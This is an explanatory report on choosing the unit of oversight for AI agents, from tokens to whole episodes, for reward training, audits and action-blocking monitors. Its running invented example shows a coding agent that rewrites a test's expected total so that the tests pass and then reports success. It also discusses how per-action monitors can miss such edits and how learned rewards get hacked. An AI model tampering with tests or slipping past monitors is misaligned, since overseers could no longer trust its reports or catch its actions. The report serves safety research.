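# Choosing the Unit of AI Oversight, from Tokens to Whole Episodes

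## The units and what they are used for

People who build or run AI systems judge what those systems produce. The unit of oversight is the stretch of output that each judgement covers, which may be a single word of an answer or everything the system did on a task, from the request to the result. The unit's size affects what a judge can notice and how many judgements somebody has to pay for. When the judgements are used in training, it also affects what the system learns.

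The choice of unit hardly matters for a chatbot that gives short answers, since the answer is the natural thing to judge. It matters a good deal for agents, which are language models that act as well as write. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop that drives a coding agent. The model reads the task and replies. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request to run a command or edit a file, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the history. The model then replies again, and the run ends with the first reply that contains no tool call. Everything from the task to that last reply is an episode, which many papers call a trajectory.

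### One repair, judged at every size

This report uses one invented example throughout. A company asks a coding agent to fix a billing error. The agent writes 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), makes 40 tool calls and works through 5 subgoals: it reproduces the error, finds the cause, repairs the code, runs the full test suite and writes up the change. The repaired code is right for most invoices but still overcharges customers who switch plans mid-month. The one test that covers this case expects a total of $45, but the repaired code gives $60. At tool call 17, the agent opens the test file and changes the expected total to $60, so all tests pass at the end.

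*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls this fault test-oracle tampering, which means changing the tests, expected outputs or other material that decides whether the work is correct. The example is short for an episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, where a turn is one complete reply by the model.

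| Unit | Verdicts needed | What a judge could notice about tool call 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Token: one word fragment | 12,000 | The "60" that replaces "45", though nothing in the number itself looks wrong |
| Segment: a run of tokens with computed boundaries, for example where the model is unsure | Depends on the method; perhaps 200 | The passage where the agent wavers between changing the code and changing the test |
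| Step: one move in written reasoning | 300 if every sentence counts as a step, 100 if every line does | A plan to change the expected total, if the agent writes one down |
| Tool call: one request to act | 40 | An edit to a test file during a repair of billing code |
| Subgoal: an intermediate result that several tool calls serve | 5 | A repair that works only against the altered test |
| Episode: the whole run | 1 | A passing test suite, or the edit too if the judge reads the full record |

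The counts for steps assume that half of the tokens are written reasoning, with 20 tokens to a sentence and three sentences to a line. Ending a step at each line break instead of each sentence therefore cuts the number of verdicts by two thirds. This can happen with steps in general because somebody has to decide where each one ends. The same is true of subgoals, but software already records the boundaries of tokens and tool calls.

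Smaller units in the table locate a problem more precisely, but they can leave out the evidence needed to recognise it. Programmers often change tests for good reasons, such as a change in the company's prices, so a judge who sees only tool call 17 cannot tell whether 45 dollars was the right total. The evidence is in the request and in what the agent found out earlier. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a harder version of this problem, in which every step is plausible given what came before, but the episode as a whole no longer matches the task the user authorised. A judge of the whole episode could fairly give the billing repair one bad mark, but someone would still have to search 40 tool calls to find the fault.

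### Training, auditing and blocking

Judgements serve three jobs, and a unit that suits one of them can be useless for another.

Scoring for training is the use with the largest literature. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, a single number for the whole episode, usually based on whether the final result is correct. Gui explains that for coding agents, the developer supplies a snapshot of a software project and a description of the problem, and the agent earns the reward if its code passes a set of tests. This scoring needs no human judgement, so developers can do it on a huge scale.

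Suppose the reward for the billing repair comes from the test suite as the agent left it. The tests pass and the reward is 1. The algorithm then calculates an advantage, a measure of how much better the output did than expected, which sets the direction and size of the update. Zhang notes that some widely used algorithms give every token in an episode the same advantage. Training then reinforces the "60" typed into the test file exactly as much as the tokens in which the agent identified the cause of the error. Changing the test this way is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer did not want. Gui lists modifying or deleting tests among its known forms. With these algorithms, when one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes an episode fail, the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means working out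 which parts of an episode caused its result.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. In the notation of *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an outcome reward model computes r = R(p, τ), one score for the problem p and the complete solution τ. A PRM computes rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), a score for step i given the problem and the steps before it. Developers use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several candidate solutions, or to filter training data.

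Even once the step is chosen as the unit, its score can measure either correctness or value. Liu and colleagues define correctness labels as recording whether the step is right in itself, and value labels as estimating the chance that it leads to a correct final answer. If passing the tests counts as a correct ending, the edit in tool call 17 would score well on value because it makes success more likely, but poorly on correctness, provided that the judge knew the old total was right. Most of this work developed in mathematics, where the steps are lines of reasoning, but it has begun to cover agents. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for the individual steps of agents that use tools.

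Auditing happens after the agent has acted. The auditor can have the complete record and time to read it slowly, and comparing the project's files before and after would immediately reveal the altered test. If the repair hasn't been released yet, the audit can still keep it out of the product. Monitors, which are separate systems (usually language models themselves) that read a model's output and score how suspicious it is, now do much of this reading. The delay before an audit varies. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The agent might well have finished a repair of 40 tool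 calls by then.

The tool call is the obvious unit for blocking because it is the last point at which an action can still be stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for a human approver of a coding agent's actions and judges each action it receives before the action runs. When the classifier refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and turns to the human. File edits inside the project directory skip the classifier, partly for speed and partly because version control keeps a history of every change, so they can be reviewed later. Tool call 17 is such an edit, so a system built to judge single actions would let it through without judging it and leave it to whoever audits the change.

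The choice of unit also matters when training blocking monitors. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor to decide at every step whether to intervene, argues that a safe-or-unsafe label on a finished episode doesn't show which step called for intervention. Rewarding the monitor once per episode can also penalize correct decisions. If the monitor rightly let tool calls 1 to 16 pass but then missed the edit, the penalty would apply to those sixteen decisions as well as to the mistake.

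### Counting hits and false alarms

A monitor's recall is the share of bad episodes it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good episodes it flags. A more sensitive setting raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

A false-alarm rate means little until one knows the unit. Anthropic counts actions instead of episodes. Its full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It also let through 17% of the real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted (83% recall), though that sample contained only 52 actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), which tests monitors for the misuse of agents, allows false alarms on up to 10% of harmless episodes. If a harmless episode had 40 tool calls, each with an independent 0.4% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least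 one would be about 15%, which is above the benchmark's limit. At the same rate per token, an episode of 12,000 tokens would set off 48 false alarms on average.

### Four choices behind "the unit"

The terms "step-level" and "trajectory-level" don't fully describe a method, because at least four things can vary independently: what the judge reads, when it judges, what its label covers and, in training, how far ahead the method optimises.

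Pramod and colleagues give a convenient vocabulary for the monitoring side. They define a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the episode that the monitor may read when it gives a score. The cadence is the set of points C at which it gives one. The scoring function turns what the monitor has read at point t into a suspicion score σₜ, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. An operator picks a threshold θ, and the monitor's first flag falls at the earliest point where the score reaches it:

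t* = min{t ∈ C : σₜ ≥ θ}

Giving a classifier more context can make it perform worse. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. When they restored the prose and the tool results, performance fell on their test set of overreaching actions. When they instead removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. For tool call 17, the user's request would be the part to keep, since "fix the billing error" does not obviously authorize a new expected total.

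How often a monitor checks a model depends mostly on money and time, and a single system can check at more than one frequency. In the monitoring that OpenAI described in August 2026, classifiers that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine tool actions and the full sequence. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

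What a monitor's label covers is easy to confuse with its view, which is what the monitor reads. Two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues test read the whole conversation so far. One rates the intent of all the tasks together, while the other, called sequential_action, rates only the agent's current action. At the billing agent's tool call 17, both would read the original request and the sixteen earlier calls, but sequential_action would rate only the edit. A PRM likewise reads the earlier steps and scores the latest. Developers can also widen the label. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model had taken steps that looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something nobody would have approved. The company responded with a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can pause the session. OpenAI now asks "what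 outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed.

The remaining choice, how far ahead training looks, concerns what happens to a label after the judge has given it. PRMs score steps, but the training algorithm updates the model on tokens, so something has to translate. *VeriGate* (2026) gives every token in step j the sum of the scores from that step to the end,

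cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

where S is the number of steps. The reasoning is that a step which looks good in isolation may lead nowhere, while a doubtful one may open the way to a solution.

If we apply the rule to the billing agent's tool calls, with +1 for each good call and −1 for the edit, call 17 gets a total of 22. It would have received 24 in a clean episode, so the edit lowers its total by 2. The edit also lowers the totals of the sixteen calls before it by 2 each, because those totals include its score. The calls after it lose nothing. If training had used only each call's own score, only call 17 would have lost anything. The judge's 40 verdicts are the same in both cases, so the horizon alone determines whether one call or seventeen are penalized. The earlier calls may deserve some of the penalty, since the agent may have edited the test because it had misread the cause of the error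 at call 12.

### Where the positions part

Researchers and companies defend almost every unit in the table. Their disagreements come down to five questions.

- Do finer labels repay their cost? The test suite yields one verdict on the billing repair for almost nothing, and 40 or 12,000 verdicts have to come from somewhere.
- Can a judge, human or machine, find the place where an episode went wrong? This is localisation, and a step-level label is worth little if the judge puts it on the wrong step.
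- Does a model learn to exploit whatever unit its training rewards? An outcome reward can teach it to edit tests. A reward for each step might teach it to write steps that merely look sound.
- Do live monitors catch harm in time, above all when it builds up over many steps? What counts is the harm window, the interval from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.
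- Does the choice of unit affect faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action? A judge of steps depends on the agent writing down why it changed 45 to 60, and training on that judge's scores may give the model a reason to stop.

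## The case for judging whole episodes

The case for one verdict per episode starts from results that a machine can check, such as a number that can be compared with a known answer or code that can be run against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on such checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its first report on the model, describes a reward with one part for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers, with no score for the reasoning itself.

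Judging whole episodes also requires fewer verdicts. Eight attempts at the billing repair need only eight, and the test suite supplies them all. Judging each tool call in the same attempts would take 320 verdicts, and judging each sentence would take 2,400. With one verdict per episode, nobody has to decide where a step ends.

Judging whole episodes also leaves a model free to find its own way of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the Nature version of the report) suggests that human-defined patterns of reasoning may limit what a model explores. The paper uses this mainly as a reason to skip the usual training on worked solutions, but it applies just as well to a judge who rewards steps that look right to people. During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to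 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. So rewards for correct answers can be enough to produce strong mathematical reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about whether rewards for steps would have held the model back.

### How one score trains every token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

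Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, so if only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its tokens would have received about +2.65.

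Two mechanisms limit each update. The first removes any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a set amount. If the limit is 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.30 improves the training objective only until it reaches 0.36. The second penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

Comparing attempts helps assign credit even when every token in an attempt gets the same number. The table below applies this method to eight attempts at the billing repair. Two of them end with all tests passing, but only one contains a proper repair. The other is the episode with the edited test.

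| What the agent does | In passing attempts | In failing attempts | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the billing log | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Finds the cause of the original error | 2 | 2 | +2.31 |
| Blames the wrong function | 0 | 4 | −2.31 |
| Repairs the mid-month case properly | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Changes the expected total to $60 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Leaves the test file alone | 1 | 6 | −1.73 |

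The sums are simplified, since a move never recurs in quite the same words and attempts differ in length. They still show how outcome rewards can separate good moves from bad ones without anyone labelling the moves. Reading the log happens in every attempt and gets no net reinforcement, while finding the cause is reinforced even though two of the attempts that found it failed. The last three rows show that, with a bad check, training reinforces editing the test just as strongly as making the proper repair, and on balance discourages leaving the tests alone.

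A defender of whole-episode verdicts would reply that the check is at fault. If the developer runs the original tests on a clean copy of the project, the attempt with the edited test fails like the other six. The proper repair then gets +2.65 and all seven failures get −0.38, still with one verdict per attempt. This approach depends on the checker, and the supplement to the Nature article likewise describes R1-Zero's success as highly dependent on a reliable reward. It names two kinds of check that had resisted reward hacking, fixed rules and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. The second kind works well for short answers but much less well for long or open-ended writing.

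GRPO also avoids the difficulty of judging unfinished work. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from what the policy has written so far. The supplement argues that this is especially hard for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict its early steps. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, a PPO parameter, was at its usual value of 0.95, and nearly as well when λ was 1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that with λ at 1, PPO credits an action with the reward that actually followed and uses the second model's prediction only as a baseline. PPO therefore improved when it relied less on predictions made partway through, though this was one comparison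 on one fairly small model.

Saving on labels this way takes more computing power to generate attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than other methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the other attempts at the same task.

### DeepSeek's objections to process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models as well, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

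- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people do not scale.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

The report does say that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search for better ones, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the added computation. The team had a similar experience with a search method that split answers into parts and used a value model to guide the search, because a fine-grained value model proved hard to train. The Nature supplement repeats the three objections almost word for word. Both versions add that the failures do not show that these approaches cannot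 produce good reasoning models, and neither gives figures for the PRM experiments. Both are best read as an experienced team's explanation of its choice.

The third objection also applies to learned judges of whole episodes. DeepSeek avoided all neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero, including those that score whole answers, because it had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking. The case for judging whole episodes is therefore strongest where a mechanical check exists, and such checks are usually available for results and rarely for reasoning.

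R1 was widely read, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential". Some later open models used more complex rewards, including some that write database queries. *BIRD-RL* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arctic-Text2SQL-R1's reward depends mainly on whether a query runs and returns the right result, while Think2SQL uses denser rewards than a simple right or wrong. A third model, Reasoning-SQL, gives credit for partial correctness. On a common test of query writing, the 7-billion-parameter versions scored 68.9% (Arctic-Text2SQL-R1), 64.0% (Reasoning-SQL) and 56.1% (Think2SQL). The model with the simplest reward scored highest, but the three came from separate projects, so the reward may not be the reason.

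### Two later attempts to add finer rewards

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried to train three small Qwen models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) to answer a question only when the answer follows from the information given. They built two sets of problems. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of equations. Half of these problems lack a necessary equation, so their correct answer is "Unknown". In the other set, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a chain of logical rules.

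The researchers tried many ways to create a useful process reward. They divided the reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step markers. They tried giving the outcome reward only to the answer and separate process rewards to the reasoning, as well as weighted mixtures of the two. The process rewards came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that checked intermediate values, or from the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave the models a useful signal on either set of problems. The researchers found it extremely hard to design a reward for each step, and any plausible design suited only one kind of problem.

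The failure of the rule-based rewards is the most interesting result because noisy labels don't obviously explain it. Each intermediate price in the price problems has a right value, so a rule can check it about as reliably as any step can be checked. But the appendix that describes these experiments gives no figures for the separate designs, and the outcome reward hardly did better. With plain GRPO, all three models scored 100% on the unsolvable price problems and 0% on the solvable ones, the same scores a model would get by always answering "Unknown".

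Putting a correct worked solution into every group of attempts did help, since each group then contained at least one success. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 99.3% on the price problems, though the smallest model reached only 60.6%. The method keeps one score per attempt, which fits the case for judging whole episodes. But it needs a complete correct solution to every problem, which is much more information than a verdict on the result.

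In BIRD-RL, Qu and colleagues report a numerical comparison of rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter agent to repair faulty database queries. In the last of four training stages, the agent could try out queries over several turns before submitting a repair, and its reward was the share of tests that the repair passed. They then repeated this stage with three kinds of extra reward. Each could add at most 0.2, and only to an attempt that had passed no tests.

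| Extra reward for attempts that pass no tests | Success rate on 500 problems |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| 0.1 if the query runs, and up to 0.1 for using the same parts of the database as the correct query | 42.8% |
| Up to 0.2 for a language model's rating of the debugging process and the repair | 41.4% |
| 0.1 if the query runs, and up to 0.1 for identifying known bugs in the reasoning | 42.0% |

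Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, saying the extra rewards steered the agent towards queries and episodes that looked plausible but did not solve the problem. They infer this from the lower success rates and did not measure the hacking directly. The differences are modest, between 8 and 15 problems out of 500. The agent had scored 40.6% before this stage, so it still improved with each of the extra rewards, but less than it did without them.

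Rewards this small could matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of attempts. If eight attempts fail every test but two earn 0.1 because their queries run, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Those two attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if the two had solved the problem completely. The division cancels the designer's decision to keep the extra reward small. On the hardest problems, where no attempt passes a test, the agent then learns only from the extra reward.

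This is good evidence for trusting an accurate check over a plausible substitute. It is weaker evidence about how large the unit should be, because all three extra rewards still gave each attempt a single number. Even the language model that read the intermediate steps rated the debugging process as a whole.

### The same case for monitors

An agent's conduct is rarely as easy to check as a test result, so the argument for whole-episode monitoring depends on what the judge can see. In the billing repair, the agent changes an expected total, runs the tests, sees them pass, and writes in its summary that all tests pass. Each step is ordinary on its own, and the summary is true, but the steps are wrong only in combination. The judge has to see both the first step and the last to tell how bad the combination is.

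A monitor that scores each tool call may have access to everything before that call, but not to what follows. Its score for call 17 can't account for whether the agent will mention the new total in its summary, or restore the old one at call 30 after finding a proper repair. Such later actions can clear the agent of suspected misconduct or confirm it. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models, which follows the entire trajectory, applies the same idea to an episode still in progress, though it too has to judge before the end.

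Reading an episode once also takes less compute than rereading it after each step. If the agent's 12,000 tokens are spread evenly over 40 tool calls, a monitor that rereads the history at every call processes about 246,000 tokens in total, unless it can reuse its earlier computation.

In the last stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general requests, where no mechanical check exists. It judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It judged harmlessness from the entire response, including the reasoning, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it.

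### What the view concedes

The main weakness of judging whole episodes is that praise and blame are spread evenly over every decision, which Shen and colleagues call "causally coarse" and which makes the training signal noisy. Other attempts in the group can make up for an unfairly penalised diagnosis, as the table of advantages showed, but only if some of them made the same diagnosis and succeeded. Longer episodes make this harder because each verdict covers more decisions. The section on the cost of finer labels discusses theoretical results on whether outcome labels are fundamentally weaker than step labels.

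If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and there is no training signal. *VeriGate* gives this limitation as a reason for adding step scores. Outcome training therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. In DeepSeek's early runs, two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on competition mathematics, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve.

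The check can also be slow. According to the original R1 report, DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long.

The other large drawback of judging whole episodes is that the verdict comes after the agent has acted. In training this does little harm, because developers can let the agent act on copies. BIRD-RL gives each attempt its own copy of a database and restores any copy that an agent has changed before using it again. A deployed agent has no such protection unless somebody builds it. If the billing agent had sent out new invoices at call 25, an audit after call 40 would find the mistake only after customers had received the wrong bills.

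## The case for judging each reasoning step

A correct result can rest on wrong reasoning, and a judge who checks only the result will approve both. Suppose the customer in the billing agent's failing test moves halfway through a month from a plan at $30 a month to one at $60. Half a month on each comes to $45, the total that the test originally expected. The agent reasons differently:

1. The customer switches from the $30 plan to the $60 plan halfway through the month.
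2. Half a month on the old plan costs $15.
3. The new plan replaces the old one, so the customer owes its full monthly price.
4. The invoice should therefore total $60.

For a customer who switched on the first of the month, the rule in step 3 would give the right total. Checking only the result would then reward the whole argument, while a judge that evaluates each step could reject step 3 whether or not the total is right.

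*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the OpenAI study behind much of the later work on process reward models (PRMs), notes that models trained on outcomes regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Step labels avoid rewarding this, show exactly where an error lies, and are easier for people to interpret. Someone who knows the company's pricing rules could check step 3 in seconds without reading the agent's other 12,000 tokens or knowing the right total in advance. Being able to check a step without knowing the final answer matters most for work whose results nobody can check.

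### Process over outcomes as a safety argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, built a broader safety argument on that last point. They worked at Ought, which was developing AI for tasks such as reviewing scientific literature. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together to improve the final result. In a process-based system, they divide the work into parts that people understand and judge each part by how well it does its own job. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its modules, without needing to see similar telescopes succeed first.

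One argument for judging each reasoning step is that training on outcomes favours skills with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention or persuading them in short conversations, because outcome data for policy or for forecasts over decades is expensive or impossible to collect. Another is that AI systems can game outcome measures. These measures can't fully separate things that are good from things that seem good, and a capable enough system will raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the task well. Stuhlmüller and Byun call process supervision "safety by construction" because it leaves no outcome measure to game.

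They did not expect this approach to win by default. Training a whole system on one metric can almost always improve that metric, but the parts lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero successfully without judging its reasoning, which is another example of the same trend.

A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, objects that the pitch confuses a plan with a hope. Developers can plan to make an AI write down each proposed step and to approve or reject it. They can only hope that the written steps are all that is going on, since the AI may do a great deal of thinking between them. Stuhlmüller and Byun do want to limit such hidden computation. The reply's answer is that an AI with very little of it would be safe but probably not much use. It expects the cost in capability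 to be very high for future systems, though perhaps zero or negative for current ones. It also doubts that steps stay small enough to check, because judging one that depends on a project's history could take as much work as redoing the project up to that point. (Most of the reply concerns a variant now called MONA, which comes up in the section on exploiting the chosen unit.)

In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry about human judges. Checking the steps of an olympiad solution or a long plan may become harder than producing the answer, and people may mark down valid reasoning that they cannot follow. The survey suggests that people instead direct automated checkers, such as code interpreters and theorem provers.

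PRMs implement only part of Ought's proposal. Ought wanted separate components with separate jobs, whereas a PRM scores text that one large model wrote from beginning to end. The PRM can approve a written step that may not reflect what produced the answer.

### Building a process reward model

Developers collect solutions, divide them into steps and get labels for the steps from people, another language model or an automatic procedure. They then train a language model to predict the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a special token follows each step, and a small network turns the model's internal state at that token into a probability that the step is correct.

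The usual label for a solution is a single number j, the position of its first wrong step. If the solution has T steps and none is wrong, j is T + 1. Writing rₜ for the PRM's probability that step t is correct, the probability it assigns to a first error at j is given by

log p(j) = 1[j ≤ T] · log(1 − rⱼ) + Σ_{t<j} log rₜ

The bracket equals 1 if there is an error and 0 if there is none. In words, every step before j has to be right and step j has to be wrong. Training adjusts the PRM to make p(j) as large as possible at the labelled position. With invented scores for the billing argument, the formula gives:

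| Step | Probability that the step is correct | Probability that it is the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer switches halfway | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 2. The old plan costs $15 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| 3. The full new price applies | 0.30 | 0.599 |
| 4. The total is $60 | 0.80 | 0.051 |
| No error | | 0.205 |

If the annotator marks step 3, training increases the 0.599 by raising the scores of steps 1 and 2 and lowering the score of step 3. The score of step 4 does not affect this value. The 0.205 in the last row is the product of all four scores, which is the chance that the whole solution is sound. Lightman and colleagues rank complete solutions by this kind of product.

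### What a label means after the first error

Step 4 follows from step 3 but gives the wrong total, $60, so it is unclear whether to call it correct. Gadetsky and colleagues use only the first error because of this ambiguity. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, removed every step after an error from some of their training data to avoid confusing the model.

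Lightman and colleagues had other reasons to stop labeling at the first mistake. Doing so kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, since both kinds of label show that a bad solution contains a mistake and step labels add only its location. It also kept the amount of labeling work similar. Without a known answer to check against, a person has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, so recording its position takes little extra work.

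This convention is awkward for models that correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three published PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made a mistake and then corrected it. The PRMs were less accurate at judging whether a solution was correct on the second set, with accuracy falling from 98% to 88%, from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Multiplying step scores has a similar effect, because one low score keeps the product low however well the solution recovers.

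Yang and colleagues therefore label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Step 4 would be wrong under these rules, but a fifth step that noticed the half month on the old plan and arrived at $45 would be right. A PRM trained on such labels had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83 on their test of individual steps, against 0.77 for the best alternative. When choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, against 77.8%. The second comparison is more convincing, since the test of individual steps probably favours a PRM trained on the same conventions.

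There is another ambiguity in what the score itself means. Gadetsky and colleagues want the probability that a step is valid. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the score after step t as

qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

This is the value label from the first section, and it can differ widely from a judgment of whether the step is correct. If the billing agent recovers from step 3 in seven of ten continuations, q₃ is 0.7 even though the step is wrong. Step 1 is valid but only restates the facts, so it may hardly change the chance of success.

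Researchers call both kinds of model PRMs, but only a validity score supports the argument that people should approve the method. A bad step can get a high value score because the result will probably turn out well, which makes the outcome the standard again. Many automatic labelling procedures produce value scores.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

Uesato and colleagues found that step and outcome supervision led to similar final error rates on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

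The annotators knew each problem's final answer but saw no worked solution, so as not to bias them towards one approach. They gave each step one of three labels:

- Neutral: the step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify.
- Positive: the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative: any other step.

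The main text describes neutral a little differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a suggestion that is technically valid but poor. The researchers could decide later how to count these steps, and the choice made little difference. Four ways of turning the labels into a ranking gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%.

At first, annotators labelled several alternatives for each step and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers then had them label complete solutions instead, stopping at the first step they labelled negative. Annotators had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and the researchers kept testing them with hidden questions throughout the work. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

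The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM rated highly, because each one was certain to contain a step that the PRM had misjudged. In a separate simulation, they estimated that labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly sampled ones.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested each reward model by generating many solutions to a problem, having the reward model choose one, and checking its answer, a procedure called best-of-N. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step, chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both an outcome reward model, trained only on final answers, and a majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored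 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The comparison was confounded because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large, and the PRM's contained many deliberately selected mistakes. Collecting matched human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the large PRM in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label.

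| Source of the labels | What the judge takes into account | What each label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large PRM, step by step | Every step | One step, up to the first error |
| Large PRM, one verdict | Every step | The whole solution, which passes only if every step does |
| Answer check | The final answer | The whole solution |

The researchers varied the training data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem and tested each model by having it choose among 500 solutions. Models trained on step labels did best at every training-set size. Those trained on the large PRM's single verdict on each solution came second, noticeably ahead of those trained on answer checks, because the PRM's verdicts did not reward right answers reached through wrong reasoning.

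Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two outcome baselines is fair. The answer check is the purer form of outcome supervision, but they suspect that MATH exaggerates its main weakness, which is that it accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. They prefer the large PRM's verdicts as the baseline but invite readers to decide for themselves. Their preference seems right for choosing a unit of oversight. The first two rows of the table differ only in what a label covers, so the gap between them measures the benefit of labeling steps rather than whole solutions. The gap between the last two rows measures the benefit of reading the reasoning, which a judge of whole episodes can also do. A developer who has only a test suite would still care most about the gap between the first and last rows.

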